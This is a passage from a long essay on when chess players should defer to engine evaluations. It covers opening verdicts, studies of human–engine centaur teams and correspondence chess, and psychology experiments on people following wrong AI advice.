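These verdicts are hard to check against results. Kaufman says White's win rates are usually much higher against the dubious defences than against the approved ones, but for the Benoni line he has only seven games, in which White scored five points. Because of the engine scores, elite players now rarely use these openings except in fast games, so new evidence to test those scores arrives slowly.

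Engines still play such openings because tournament organisers assign them. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, a report on the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's 19th season, describes Stockfish and Leela both holding draws as Black in a main line of the King's Indian. They also drew games in other openings, including the Pirc and the Benoni. These draws fit what Kaufman expects, which is that most positions between +0.50 and +1.00 are drawn with perfect play. His warning is for human players, who are less likely to find the defence.

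### A score that surprised a grandmaster

In the Scheveningen Variation of the Sicilian Defence, Black places pawns on d6 and e6 and accepts less space in return for a solid, flexible position. A generation of players learned these positions from the games between Karpov and Kasparov. In *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, grandmaster Sadler recounts a game in which Stockfish, as White against Leela, reached a position of this type after 20 moves and scored it at +1.89, an almost decisive advantage. Peter Heine Nielsen, a grandmaster who helps Carlsen prepare, expressed amazement while commentating. Sadler didn't doubt the score, but he was astonished that such a position might simply be bad for Black.

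White had a pawn on h6, as in the attacks on the Grünfeld. Stockfish opened a file towards Black's king, used the pawn to threaten checkmate on g7, and reached an easily won king-and-pawn ending. White also won when the engines switched sides. Two seasons later, Stockfish and Leela each won as White in a related line where White attacks with 6.g4.

These results suggest that the Scheveningen is difficult for Black even when an engine is defending. They are weaker evidence for Stockfish's score of +1.89, because the engines choose their own moves once the assigned opening ends, and the return game may not have reached the position it scored.

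The surprising score came from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function, which it still used in the 17th season. It played its first final with a neural network in the 19th. Networks did correct older programs' views of openings, but an older program could also overturn what grandmasters had learned, at least when it had powerful hardware and plenty of time.

### Why accept the newer verdict?

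People usually decide that an older engine was wrong about a position because a newer one scores it differently. That reasoning is circular if the newer score is the only evidence, since the next engine's score may differ again. The newer engine's overall strength is a reason to prefer its score, but more specific evidence is sometimes available.

Engines can play out the disputed position twice, switching sides between the games. Suppose a newer engine rates White as much better and an older one rates the position as level. If the newer engine wins with both colours, it may just be the stronger player. If White wins both games, the position probably favours White, at least between engines of that strength. Leela was White in both of the Catalan games that Doknjas cites, so those games don't show which explanation is right. The Scheveningen pair is better evidence. In that season's final,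 White won both games in seven pairs.

Even two wins for White may reflect how badly both engines defend a certain kind of position. White won convincingly in the Czech Benoni in the 18th season, but in the 19th both engines held it as Black. Two games are also a tiny sample when the disputed advantage is small. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) ranked White's first moves by their results in games between strength-limited versions of Stockfish. At one strength setting, the 95% interval for one move's rank ran from first to ninth. The player could learn almost nothing from two Caro-Kann games about whether White's edge is +0.30 or +0.10.

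Following a concrete line can settle a larger disagreement between engines. In the ninth game of the 19th season's final, Leela played a King's Gambit as White and gave up a knight and later a bishop to attack. Stockfish scored the position at −1.55, a large advantage for Black, while Leela scored it at −0.11. At move 16 Stockfish changed its planned line, and its score moved close to Leela's. It seems to have misjudged a knight move four moves further along the original line. The game ended in a draw. Leela had evaluated this position more accurately, although Stockfish won the match 54.5 to 45.5.

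Agreement is most useful when it comes from sources that couldn't have learned the verdict from each other. The best evidence of this kind concerns the Berlin Defence. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Kramnik recalls that engines of the 1990s gave White around +1 in the Berlin endgame, higher than Kaufman's figures. Kramnik relied on human judgment instead, and thought Black's only real problems were that the king could no longer castle and the rooks were hard to connect. AlphaZero, which learned without any human games, later showed a strong preference for the same defence against 1.e4. Neither opinion can have been copied from the other. However, the line AlphaZero considered most likely avoids the endgame Kramnik defended, so AlphaZero's preference supports the Berlin as a whole more than his view of that endgame.

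Different engines may also prefer different moves without disagreeing much about the position. *Diversifying AI* (2023) trained versions of AlphaZero to play in different styles and compared their choices in 3,233 opening positions. With 400 search simulations per move, the versions chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position. With 100,000, the average fell to 1.65, but many positions still had more than one candidate. In eight popular openings that the paper examined more closely, top grandmasters also play every move the versions chose. A player whose move isn't the engine's first choice therefore needs to know how much worse it is, because the difference may be very small.

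A bias shared by the engines would be harder to detect. Kaufman says the main reason so many old defences now look dubious is that newer engines evaluate space more accurately. If neural networks instead overrate space, many of these revisions could be wrong for the same reason. White's good results against cramped defences in human games are evidence from outside the engines, but people may do badly in cramped positions that a perfect player would hold.

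These cases also don't show how often engines are wrong about openings, since Doknjas and Kaufman chose many of them because the verdict had changed. To estimate how many of today's verdicts will be overturned, someone would have to take a random sample of old verdicts and count how many have been overturned.

### What people have learned from engines

A player who can learn the reason for an engine's evaluation no longer has to rely on the engine's record alone. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn ideas in AlphaZero's play that people hadn't yet found.

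The researchers first had to find the ideas inside the network. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a line it prefers and other lines it rejects. Each position in these lines produces a pattern of activity in the network, which the researchers wrote as a list of numbers, z. They looked for a direction v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. Such a direction represents something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

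Many of these directions were useless or represented ideas people already knew, so the researchers tested each one. They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each direction, and kept the direction only if the training helped that version with new examples. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games, and dropped directions they could explain just as well using the human games.

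Each grandmaster then tried to solve puzzles built on three or four of the remaining ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, so that Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The reason for the detour appears several moves later, when White can sacrifice the queen, which works only because the pawn on h6 has weakened Black's king. A player who sees this line can check that reason.

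The study had only four players and no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance. More importantly for deference, the study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero better, which improves their chess only where AlphaZero is right.

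There is less evidence about how engine ideas spread among ordinary players. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (2023) used 3.45 million games to study whether players copy successful moves or the moves of successful players. An engine's bad recommendation should eventually fall out of use if people copy moves that score well, but it can spread without anyone testing it if they copy famous players who rely on engines. The games end in 2019, so they cover only the start of the neural-network period.

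Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, examined 3.9 million tournament games from 2015 to 2023. The share of draws was about 24% before the pandemic, with no upward trend, and about 28% afterwards. The rise was about as large when the same two players met again with the same colours. Players rated 2000 now drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before the pandemic, and this rating gap was larger for weaker players.

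The timing fits the release in September 2020 of Stockfish 12, which was free and the first version with a neural network. Ben-Moshe and Genesove write that players had still sometimes doubted engines in closed or strategic positions, and that this release almost entirely ended that doubt. They say preparation then shifted from questioning a recommended move to understanding it. This would be a large increase in deference, but they have no data on preparation, openings or engine use, and the pandemic may have changed how people play in other ways. More draws wouldn't prove that the engines' evaluations were right either. Two players who have memorised the same drawing line will usually draw, even if one of them missed a win that the engine had also missed.

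### Is the engine's verdict the one a player needs?

A position that an engine correctly rates as level between perfect players may still be a poor choice for a particular person. The best evidence for this is Park's study of 1,661 opening positions with scores close to zero.

For each game, Park predicted White's score from the players' ratings and the time control, then subtracted the prediction from the actual result. The average difference in a position is its skew, δ. Random luck produces some skew in any position, so Park divided the players' accounts into two groups, A and B, and kept only games between members of the same group. He then fitted

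δ_B = β · δ_A + error,

after subtracting the average skew of each opening family. If the skews were only luck, β would be about 0. If they carried over fully to the other group, it would be about 1. The estimate was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.74. It rose to 0.94 for the most popular positions, where luck matters less. When Park compared the skews from October 2025 with those from June 2026, the slope was 0.90.

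Engine error is an unlikely explanation. Leela also scored 1,660 of the 1,661 positions as roughly level, and the small differences in Stockfish's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in skew within opening families.

Most skews were small, but 71 positions favoured the same side by at least five percentage points in both groups. A five-point skew is worth about as much as a 50-point rating advantage. Some of these positions were sharp gambits and others were quiet, including one from the Advance Variation of the Caro-Kann with a skew of 8 to 11 points. In the 71 positions, the disadvantaged side took about 4.2 seconds over its next move and the other side about 2.5, compared with 3.2 in similar positions with little skew.

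The extra thinking time could mean that one side has harder decisions, or that the other side is playing moves it prepared at home. Park can't separate these explanations because players choose their own openings. Someone who takes up a line because it scores well may not get the same results as players who already specialise in it. About three-quarters of the data comes from blitz games, and there were too few slow games for a reliable estimate.

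Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, approaches the problem from the engine's recommended line. A score assumes that both sides will play good moves, so it may be of little use to someone who can't find them. Barthelemy takes the gap Δ between the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn, and models the chance that a person picks the best one as

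p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀)).

Δ₀ is smaller for better players, at 10 for an expert and 100 for a beginner. If the gap is 50 at each of eight half-moves, an expert would find all eight best moves about 95% of the time and a beginner about 2%. Barthelemy turns this probability into a measure of complexity, the entropy S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈), which runs from 0 for a line of obvious moves to 8 for a line of pure guesses. He treats lines with S above 4 as hard for people to handle.

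In about 9,500 positions from a 2023 world rapid chess championship, beginners and intermediate players often faced lines above that limit, even when one side was far ahead. For experts, the difficult lines were concentrated in positions scored between −1.00 and +1.00, which made up 64% of the total. Barthelemy concludes that engines should show how complex a line is as well as its score.

These figures come from the model, not from watching people try to follow the lines. The measure also counts a position as difficult whenever the two best moves are close in value, even if both are good. A player with two equally safe ways to defend the Caro-Kann loses nothing by choosing the one the engine ranks second. A more useful warning would show how much a player is likely to lose by choosing a natural alternative.

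The opponent's preparation also matters. Kaufman thinks a dubious defence is fine against an opponent who hasn't had a chance to prepare for it. He advises against repeating one when opponents can look up the player's earlier games, check the line with an engine, and memorise the best moves. The engine's score is a better guide against such opponents because they will be playing the engine's moves for the first part of the game.

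## Results of human and engine teams in chess

The Caro-Kann player can also combine their own judgment with the engine's, by choosing which moves it analyses and comparing its answers with those of other engines. Chess players call a team of a person and one or more engines a centaur. Centaurs have played many tournament games against engines playing alone, and the results are evidence of when a person's involvement helps.

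### The 2005 Freestyle tournament

In Freestyle chess, players may use any help they like, including engines, databases and other people. The PAL Group, an Abu Dhabi company, sponsored a series of these tournaments on an internet chess server from 2005 to 2008. *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that a team called ZackS won the first one, beating the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong partner by 2.5 to 1.5 in the final. ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. Some people suspected that Garry Kasparov had secretly helped them, but he denied it.

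The winners explain their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). Their US ratings were 1685 and 1381, about 1,000 points below those of some grandmasters in the event. They used three ordinary computers, mostly running the engines Shredder 8, Fritz 8 and Junior 7. For each decision they chose candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from the moves the engines agreed on. Each analysed different lines, and when one found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

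Cramton and Stephen say they knew how each engine evaluated certain types of position. They also say they could overcome the horizon effect, which is an engine's failure to account for events just beyond where its search stops.

Their only win in the final came in the third game, and they had done much of the work for it beforehand. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of games on the server. On move 16, White advanced a pawn to f6, an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game. Opening books listed the position as fine for Black, because White usually retreated a bishop instead.

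The team also overruled the engines at least once, on move 23. Nearly all the engines preferred a quiet pawn move, but Cramton and Stephen moved the queen first, reasoning that Black would then have to misplace his own queen to advance his central pawns. They played the pawn move one turn later, so the two choices may not have differed much. A few moves after that, Fritz rated Black slightly better, but White won.

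They had more trouble in very complicated positions, where they ran short of time. In an earlier match they couldn't reach a clear conclusion about one such position and nearly lost. In the next game they had the better position, argued about how to continue, and lost the advantage.

### Kasparov's claim about process

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010), who first proposed computer-assisted chess, argues from this event that a weak player with a machine and a better process beat a strong computer alone. He finds it more remarkable that the same combination beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. He adds that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

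The 2005 event is weak evidence for a general rule. The final had only one decisive game out of four, and it's hard to separate the effect of the team's process during play from that of its opening preparation. Later tournaments are a better test.

Hydra did much better the following year, when a team that relied on it won the second tournament, according to the summaries of earlier events in Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). That event had a faster time limit, and four engines playing alone reached the final. The organisers then lengthened the games to give people more time for analysis.

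In June 2007, an entry called Mission Control came first out of 112 in the main stage of the sixth tournament, with five wins and three draws. It was the engine Rybka running on 32 processors, with nobody choosing its moves. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engine-only entries, but about half of the participants had let their engines play automatically, so engines alone qualified at roughly the same rate as centaurs. ZackS finished 54th, with four points out of eight.

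Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster and longtime promoter of Freestyle chess, reported on the final in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). His account shows that the centaur and engine-only categories overlapped. Flyingfatman, one of the engine-only qualifiers, had switched to centaur play for its last few games. Klosterfrau, listed as a centaur, let an engine play seven of its nine games in the final and still tied for second place. Even Mission Control depended on its operator to prepare the opening moves.

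Mission Control came sixth in the final, with four points out of nine. In the first round it lost in 26 moves to Flyingfatman, by then a centaur. Flyingfatman, playing White, chose a sharp line of the Sicilian Defence with a fairly new move, and Mission Control kept replying quickly. On move 24, Flyingfatman began an attack that worked only because of a sacrifice on move 30. The engine's search didn't reach the sacrifice until two or three moves later, when it was too late to avoid it. In the seventh round, another opponent tried the same variation, and Mission Control drew by changing its 17th move.

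The winners were Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an expert on the French Defence, both international masters. They scored six points, half a point more than three other teams. This result supports Kasparov's view that a centaur could beat a much more powerful computer. It isn't evidence that weak players with a good process can do the same, because Vasik was a strong player who had also written the engine that Mission Control used.

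Nickel also published ratings based on 2,445 Freestyle games. Rajlich had 2740 after 62 games and ZackS had 2616 after 65. With a gap of 124 points, ZackS would be expected to score about 33% against Rajlich. But ZackS was rated above the entries of the grandmasters Petr Hába and Tony Kosten, both rated 2560. So two club players could do better than some grandmasters over many games, although their method didn't make up for every other advantage.

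### Grading the moves

Tournament results depend on a small number of wins, but each game contains dozens of moves that someone can grade. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) used Stockfish 4 to grade moves from Freestyle tournaments, engine competitions and correspondence championships. Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, collected 4,374 performances, each with at least 100 moves by one player, team or engine. Stockfish searched each position to a depth of 19 half-moves. Regan then calculated three measures of quality:

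- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice;
- the average error, meaning how much worse the chosen moves were by Stockfish's scores;
- the average error after scaling, which counts a given loss for less when one side is already well ahead.

Players, and to a lesser degree engines, make larger errors by the raw scores when a position is unbalanced, and the scaling corrects for this. Regan left out positions where either side was ahead by more than 3.00.

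For the years 2005 to 2008, he compared 850 Freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone. If the two groups had played equally well, each would have had about half of the best results. Freestyle entries had 8 of the top 10 performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 for matching Stockfish's moves. On the two error measures, they had slightly fewer than half of the best results.

Regan traces the difference to matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines. The engines in these matches had a much lower average error than those in other computer events. They had two hours for their first 40 moves, while Freestyle teams had 60 or 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. The extra time may explain part of their low error.

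The measures can also disagree because matching counts every departure from Stockfish's choice equally, however small the resulting loss in evaluation. In an invented example, a team matches 60 moves out of 100, loses 0.02 on each of 39 others, and loses 2.50 on the remaining one, for an average error of about 0.033. An engine that matches only 55 moves but loses 0.05 on each of the rest has an average error of about 0.023. The team matches more often but has the higher average error because of one bad move.

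Grading by another engine also favours teams whose moves resemble the grader's. Regan's earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, and many Freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka. He switched to Stockfish to reduce this bias. But a team that favours moves on which several engines agree may still match Stockfish more often, even where all the engines are wrong.

Stockfish also rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move in this study, far less than the players did. Regan argues that a weaker grader can still detect differences in overall quality, just as a net can be used to compare the density of particles in two lakes even if most slip through. His argument is reasonable for an average over thousands of ordinary moves, but it fails where a team has seen further than the grader, because the team's better move then counts as a mismatch and often as an error. If people contribute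 mainly by finding such moves, the study understates their contribution.

### Centaurs against engines in 2014

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 allowed a more direct comparison. It had 30 entrants, who each played the other 29 and could decide before every round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives the results of the 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 rounds. The centaurs led by 53.5 to 42.5:

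| Centaur's colour | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 65% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44% |

The centaurs had White more often, which helped them. Weighting the two colours equally lowers their score from 55.7% to 54.4%. A score of 54.4% corresponds to a rating advantage of about 30 points. With 96 games, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the lead could be due to chance.

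Unequal hardware makes the result harder to interpret. A private engine called Cryptic, running on some of the most powerful machines in the event, played 30 of the games, winning four and losing four, so the centaurs' whole lead came from games against the other engines. Some centaurs had several computers, so part of that lead may reflect better equipment.

Nickel attributes most of the centaurs' success to openings, because 20 of their 24 wins came with White and the lead almost disappeared when they gained nothing from the opening. The centaur team Intagrand won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points out of 29 (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). According to Ang's *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (2014), the runner-up, Alcala, finished a point behind and had competed alone against teams with much more hardware.

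A few months earlier, in *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed what people contribute to such teams. They direct the search, manage the clock, prepare opening traps, and notice where engines disagree so that they can examine those lines more deeply. He considered noticing disagreements especially important because it might remain useful after the other advantages shrank. But as engines improve, people have to look deeper to find a serious disagreement, and it becomes harder to tell which engine to trust.

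A 2014 game shows how such a disagreement can matter. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, could exchange queens or give check with his queen and continue the attack. The check would have won, but several engines scored both moves as roughly level. He trusted them, exchanged queens and drew. His opponent, William Fuller, had noticed during the game that the engine Komodo was analysing the check, and realised how strong the move was.

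In later tests on a four-core computer, Houdini 4 took 80 minutes before it first ranked the check as the best move, and Stockfish took about three. When testers entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning rook sacrifice in about half a minute. So Günes needed only to suspect that the check deserved a closer look and have an engine examine it, not to judge the position better than the engines. A grader searching to depth 19, like Regan's, would probably have marked the winning move as a mismatch.

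Human involvement also has disadvantages. Nickel notes that centaurs spend time operating their engines and coordinating their helpers, while an engine alone can analyse without interruption, even during the opponent's turn. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists 15 games from the event in which mistakes such as mouse slips, mistyped moves, needless resignations and engine bugs affected or may have affected the result. In one, a player meant to capture a piece with a rook but moved the rook to the wrong square and lost. Such errors are weak evidence about chess judgment, but they can hide a small advantage that comes from good judgment.

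Cowen reports that some users of an engine forum believed people no longer added anything in games of about 90 minutes, but still did in games with a day per move. The 2014 results don't settle whether they were right about the 90-minute games. In 2017 an engine won another Freestyle event, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best team of human and engine came third.

### Plans beyond the engine's horizon

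In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, so a person has the most time to improve on an engine. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. Jon Edwards, who won its 32nd world championship, describes three of his games in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) as examples of human play that the engines of the time could not match.

Against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, Edwards reached a position analysed in a well-known opening book. The book's line led to an ending with queens and opposite-coloured bishops in which White was a pawn up. Engines favoured White there, but Black could draw by blocking the dark squares. Edwards instead played a new rook move that led to an ending with rooks and the same bishops. He judged this ending to be winning, although the engines couldn't search far enough to show it, and he won on move 77.

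In 2017 Edwards played a bishop move against Evgeny Lobanov that seemed to lose a piece in a shallow search. A deeper search showed that White could sacrifice the same bishop four moves later and win. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month later, Anand reached the same position and chose a different move. Here, as in the game Günes drew, the person contributed by suggesting a move that an engine could then check.

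The third example is Edwards's game against Sergey Osipov in the world championship final. Edwards had a four-step plan to make Black advance a pawn to b3, after which he expected to double his rooks and break through. He needed 37 moves to get the pawn to b5, and continuing would have taken so long that Black could have claimed a draw under the fifty-move rule. He tried something else, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

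Of the three examples, this is the weakest evidence that a person could outplay an engine. The manoeuvring may have been beyond the engines' search, but it didn't produce a win, and there is no proof that the rest of the plan would have worked. Edwards also chose the examples himself. They show that engines could miss good plans, but not how often a person's long-term plan was worse than the engine's move.

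Edwards thinks the opportunities for people to improve on engines' play are disappearing. When he analysed his old correspondence games with neural-network engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He suggests that people's main remaining hope may be slow manoeuvring in positions with fixed pawns, as in the Osipov game. Edwards became world correspondence champion with only two wins, at least one of which came from an opponent's clerical error.

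### What the draws show

Most correspondence chess games now end in draws. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) gives the draw rate as around 98% in many tournaments. The current world championship final, the 34th, began in December 2024. According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), 54% of its games had finished by 23 August 2026, all as draws. The unfinished games may include some wins, since players can agree to a draw early but usually need longer to win.

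Some people conclude that a human partner no longer adds anything. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) summarises a prediction by the writer Gwern Branwen that no useful partnership between a person and a machine would last more than ten years, because people would soon become only a liability. The draws fit this view, since players who still had much better ideas than their opponents' engines should win occasionally.

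But nearly all correspondence players use strong engines, so their games compare one human and engine team with another. If every player added the same amount to the engine's play, their contributions would cancel out, and the results would look the same as if no player added anything.

Draws can also hide a real difference in skill. If chess is a draw with perfect play, one player may understand a position better and still be unable to win against adequate defence. Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, shows how this limits ratings. If a player's expected score is s, the rating system puts the advantage at

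D = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

A person who draws one of 50 games against an engine and loses the rest scores 1%, so by the Elo formula the engine can't be rated more than about 800 points higher. In correspondence chess, if 98% of games are draws and one player wins all the others, that player scores 51%, an advantage of only 7 points. When draws are this common, even a large difference in understanding would produce a tiny difference in rating.

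Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, has proposed a finer scoring system, and Nickel organised a tournament of 78 correspondence games to test it, starting in November 2025. The winner of a game gets 5 points and the loser 0. A draw in which one side ends with more material can give that side 3 points and the other 1, while an equal draw gives each side 2. If some players regularly got the better draws, that would suggest a difference between players that ordinary results don't show.

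A reader of Nickel's article objected that the side with more material doesn't always have better winning chances, and that players might avoid sacrifices under this system. The new scores may also reward a different skill. Engines are designed to win or draw, not to gain an extra pawn in a drawn ending, so an operator might contribute a skill under Rutar's rules that would have no value under the ordinary ones.

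The draws do limit how much a person's contribution can matter in practice, because what operators add in top correspondence games hardly ever turns a draw into a win. A player who overrules the engine's +0.30 in the Caro-Kann can't cite these results as evidence that experienced people often overrule engines successfully.

### A match that could settle the question

A direct test would be a long match between a skilled operator using engines and an engine playing alone. Both sides would need the same engine versions, opening files, tablebases and total computing power. The operator could divide that power among several engines, choose which lines to search, and overrule the engines' choice of move.

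Balanced openings would probably produce too few wins. With 98% draws, 800 games would give about 16 decisive ones. The operator would need to win at least 12 of those for the result to be reasonably convincing, since an operator no stronger than the opponent would do that well by chance about 4% of the time. The match could instead use unbalanced openings, as engine championships do, with the two sides playing each one twice, swapping colours. If draws were as common as in 2014 and the operator's true score were 54.4%, it would take about 200 games for the operator's lead to reach twice its standard error.

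The organisers should repeat the match at several time limits, because an operator might improve the engine's play with a day per move but worsen it in an hour-long game. They should also let players correct mistyped moves and include a novice who only enters the engine's first choice. If the skilled operator and the novice did equally well, the operator's chess judgment would have added nothing.

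A record of each intervention would make the match more useful to someone deciding whether to defer. It should distinguish cases where the operator made the engine search a neglected move and then accepted its new evaluation from cases where the operator rejected an evaluation that hadn't changed. Only the second kind would test whether the Caro-Kann player should keep believing that Black is equal after the engine has examined every line the player can suggest. Among the successes in these tournaments whose details we know, most involved preparation or a better-directed search.

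## Experiments on when people follow wrong advice

Tournaments seldom show how people respond to wrong advice from an engine, because nobody knows at the time that it is wrong. Psychologists can study this by choosing questions with known answers, having a system give wrong advice on some of them, and recording whether people follow it. Participants in the experiments below, which don't involve chess, are in much the same position as the Caro-Kann player. They have an opinion, get conflicting advice from a system, and must decide whether to change their minds.

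### How researchers measure reliance

In the usual design, a person answers a question, sees the system's advice and then answers again. The experimenter needs the first answer to tell whether the advice changed anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, and 20 of them used this design.

When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, define as

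WoA = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If the Caro-Kann player starts at 0.00, sees the engine's +0.30 and settles on +0.10, the weight is one-third. A weight of 0 means the player ignored the engine, and a weight of 1 means the player fully adopted its score. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people move about 30% of the way towards advice on average. Moving halfway would generally be rational if the advice is independent of the person's own estimate, though the best weight also depends on which is more accurate. Researchers can measure the weight of advice without an answer key, but without one they can't tell whether the second answer was better than the first.

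When a question has two possible answers and the experimenter knows the right one, a disagreement can end in four ways. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, define them as follows, though they call under-reliance "incorrect self-reliance":

| First answer | System's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
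| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Researchers usually count over-reliance as automation bias, and many count under-reliance as algorithm aversion. Each row gives a success rate: how often people keep a right answer when the advice is wrong, and how often they drop a wrong answer when the advice is right. Both rates are needed because someone who always follows the system scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

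If a person's first answer already matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on it. A doctor who diagnoses flu, sees the system diagnose flu and sticks with flu may trust the system completely or may have ignored it. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed still used an older definition, which counts any final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was wrong from the start.

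Relying too much on advice for particular questions doesn't prove that someone has a bad policy. A player who always follows an engine gives up their own right answer whenever the engine contradicts it. But if the engine is much stronger, the player would make even more mistakes by overruling it on hunches, as did the people who tried to guess when a light would flash red.

### Helpful and unhelpful assistants

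Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people stop following an assistant that keeps giving them wrong answers. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, no better than guessing.

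Participants then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered those questions again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer, and a mixed one did each half the time. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the assistant's answer in that last conversation:

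| Experiment and last question | Told the right answers? | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: participant confident and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4: participant confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

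In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. They followed the unhelpful assistant less than the helpful one, but 61% adopted its answer even after seeing it be wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants were unsure of their answers to the last question.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students but never told them the right answers. The assistant's record then made no difference.

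The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for a wrong answer to it, so following the assistant meant giving up a right answer. With feedback, 67% of students who talked to the helpful assistant followed it, compared with 21% of those who talked to the unhelpful one, which was consistently wrong. Without feedback, 38% followed the helpful assistant and 48% followed the unhelpful one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

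The 67% is also an error rate. Those students had seen the assistant give four right answers out of four, so they sensibly concluded that it was reliable and accepted its wrong fifth answer. Feedback taught people how far to trust the assistant in general, but not how to recognise when it was wrong.

Some students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. With feedback, 25% followed hints from a helpful source and 6% followed hints from an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. An engine's +0.30 is more like a hint than a conversation, so it may sway the Caro-Kann player less than a chatbot's arguments would. But the students knew only that the hints came from "an experimental AI assistant", whereas the player knows that the engine is stronger than any human.

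The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers, who were other participants arguing for assigned answers. Everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In the first conversation, when the adviser disagreed with them, 83% adopted the model's answer and 50% adopted the human's. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these assistants starts high and falls only when they learn of errors.

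Participants without feedback still noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, those who disagreed with the assistant accepted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had rejected some of its wrong answers didn't become more wary of the assistant itself. Even with feedback, people sometimes followed an assistant they considered unreliable. Students in the first experiment rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still took its advice on the last question.

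People who were right were somewhat harder to persuade when they were more confident. Across the experiments, the researchers estimate that the model would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade than others, though people who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

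### When nobody can supply feedback

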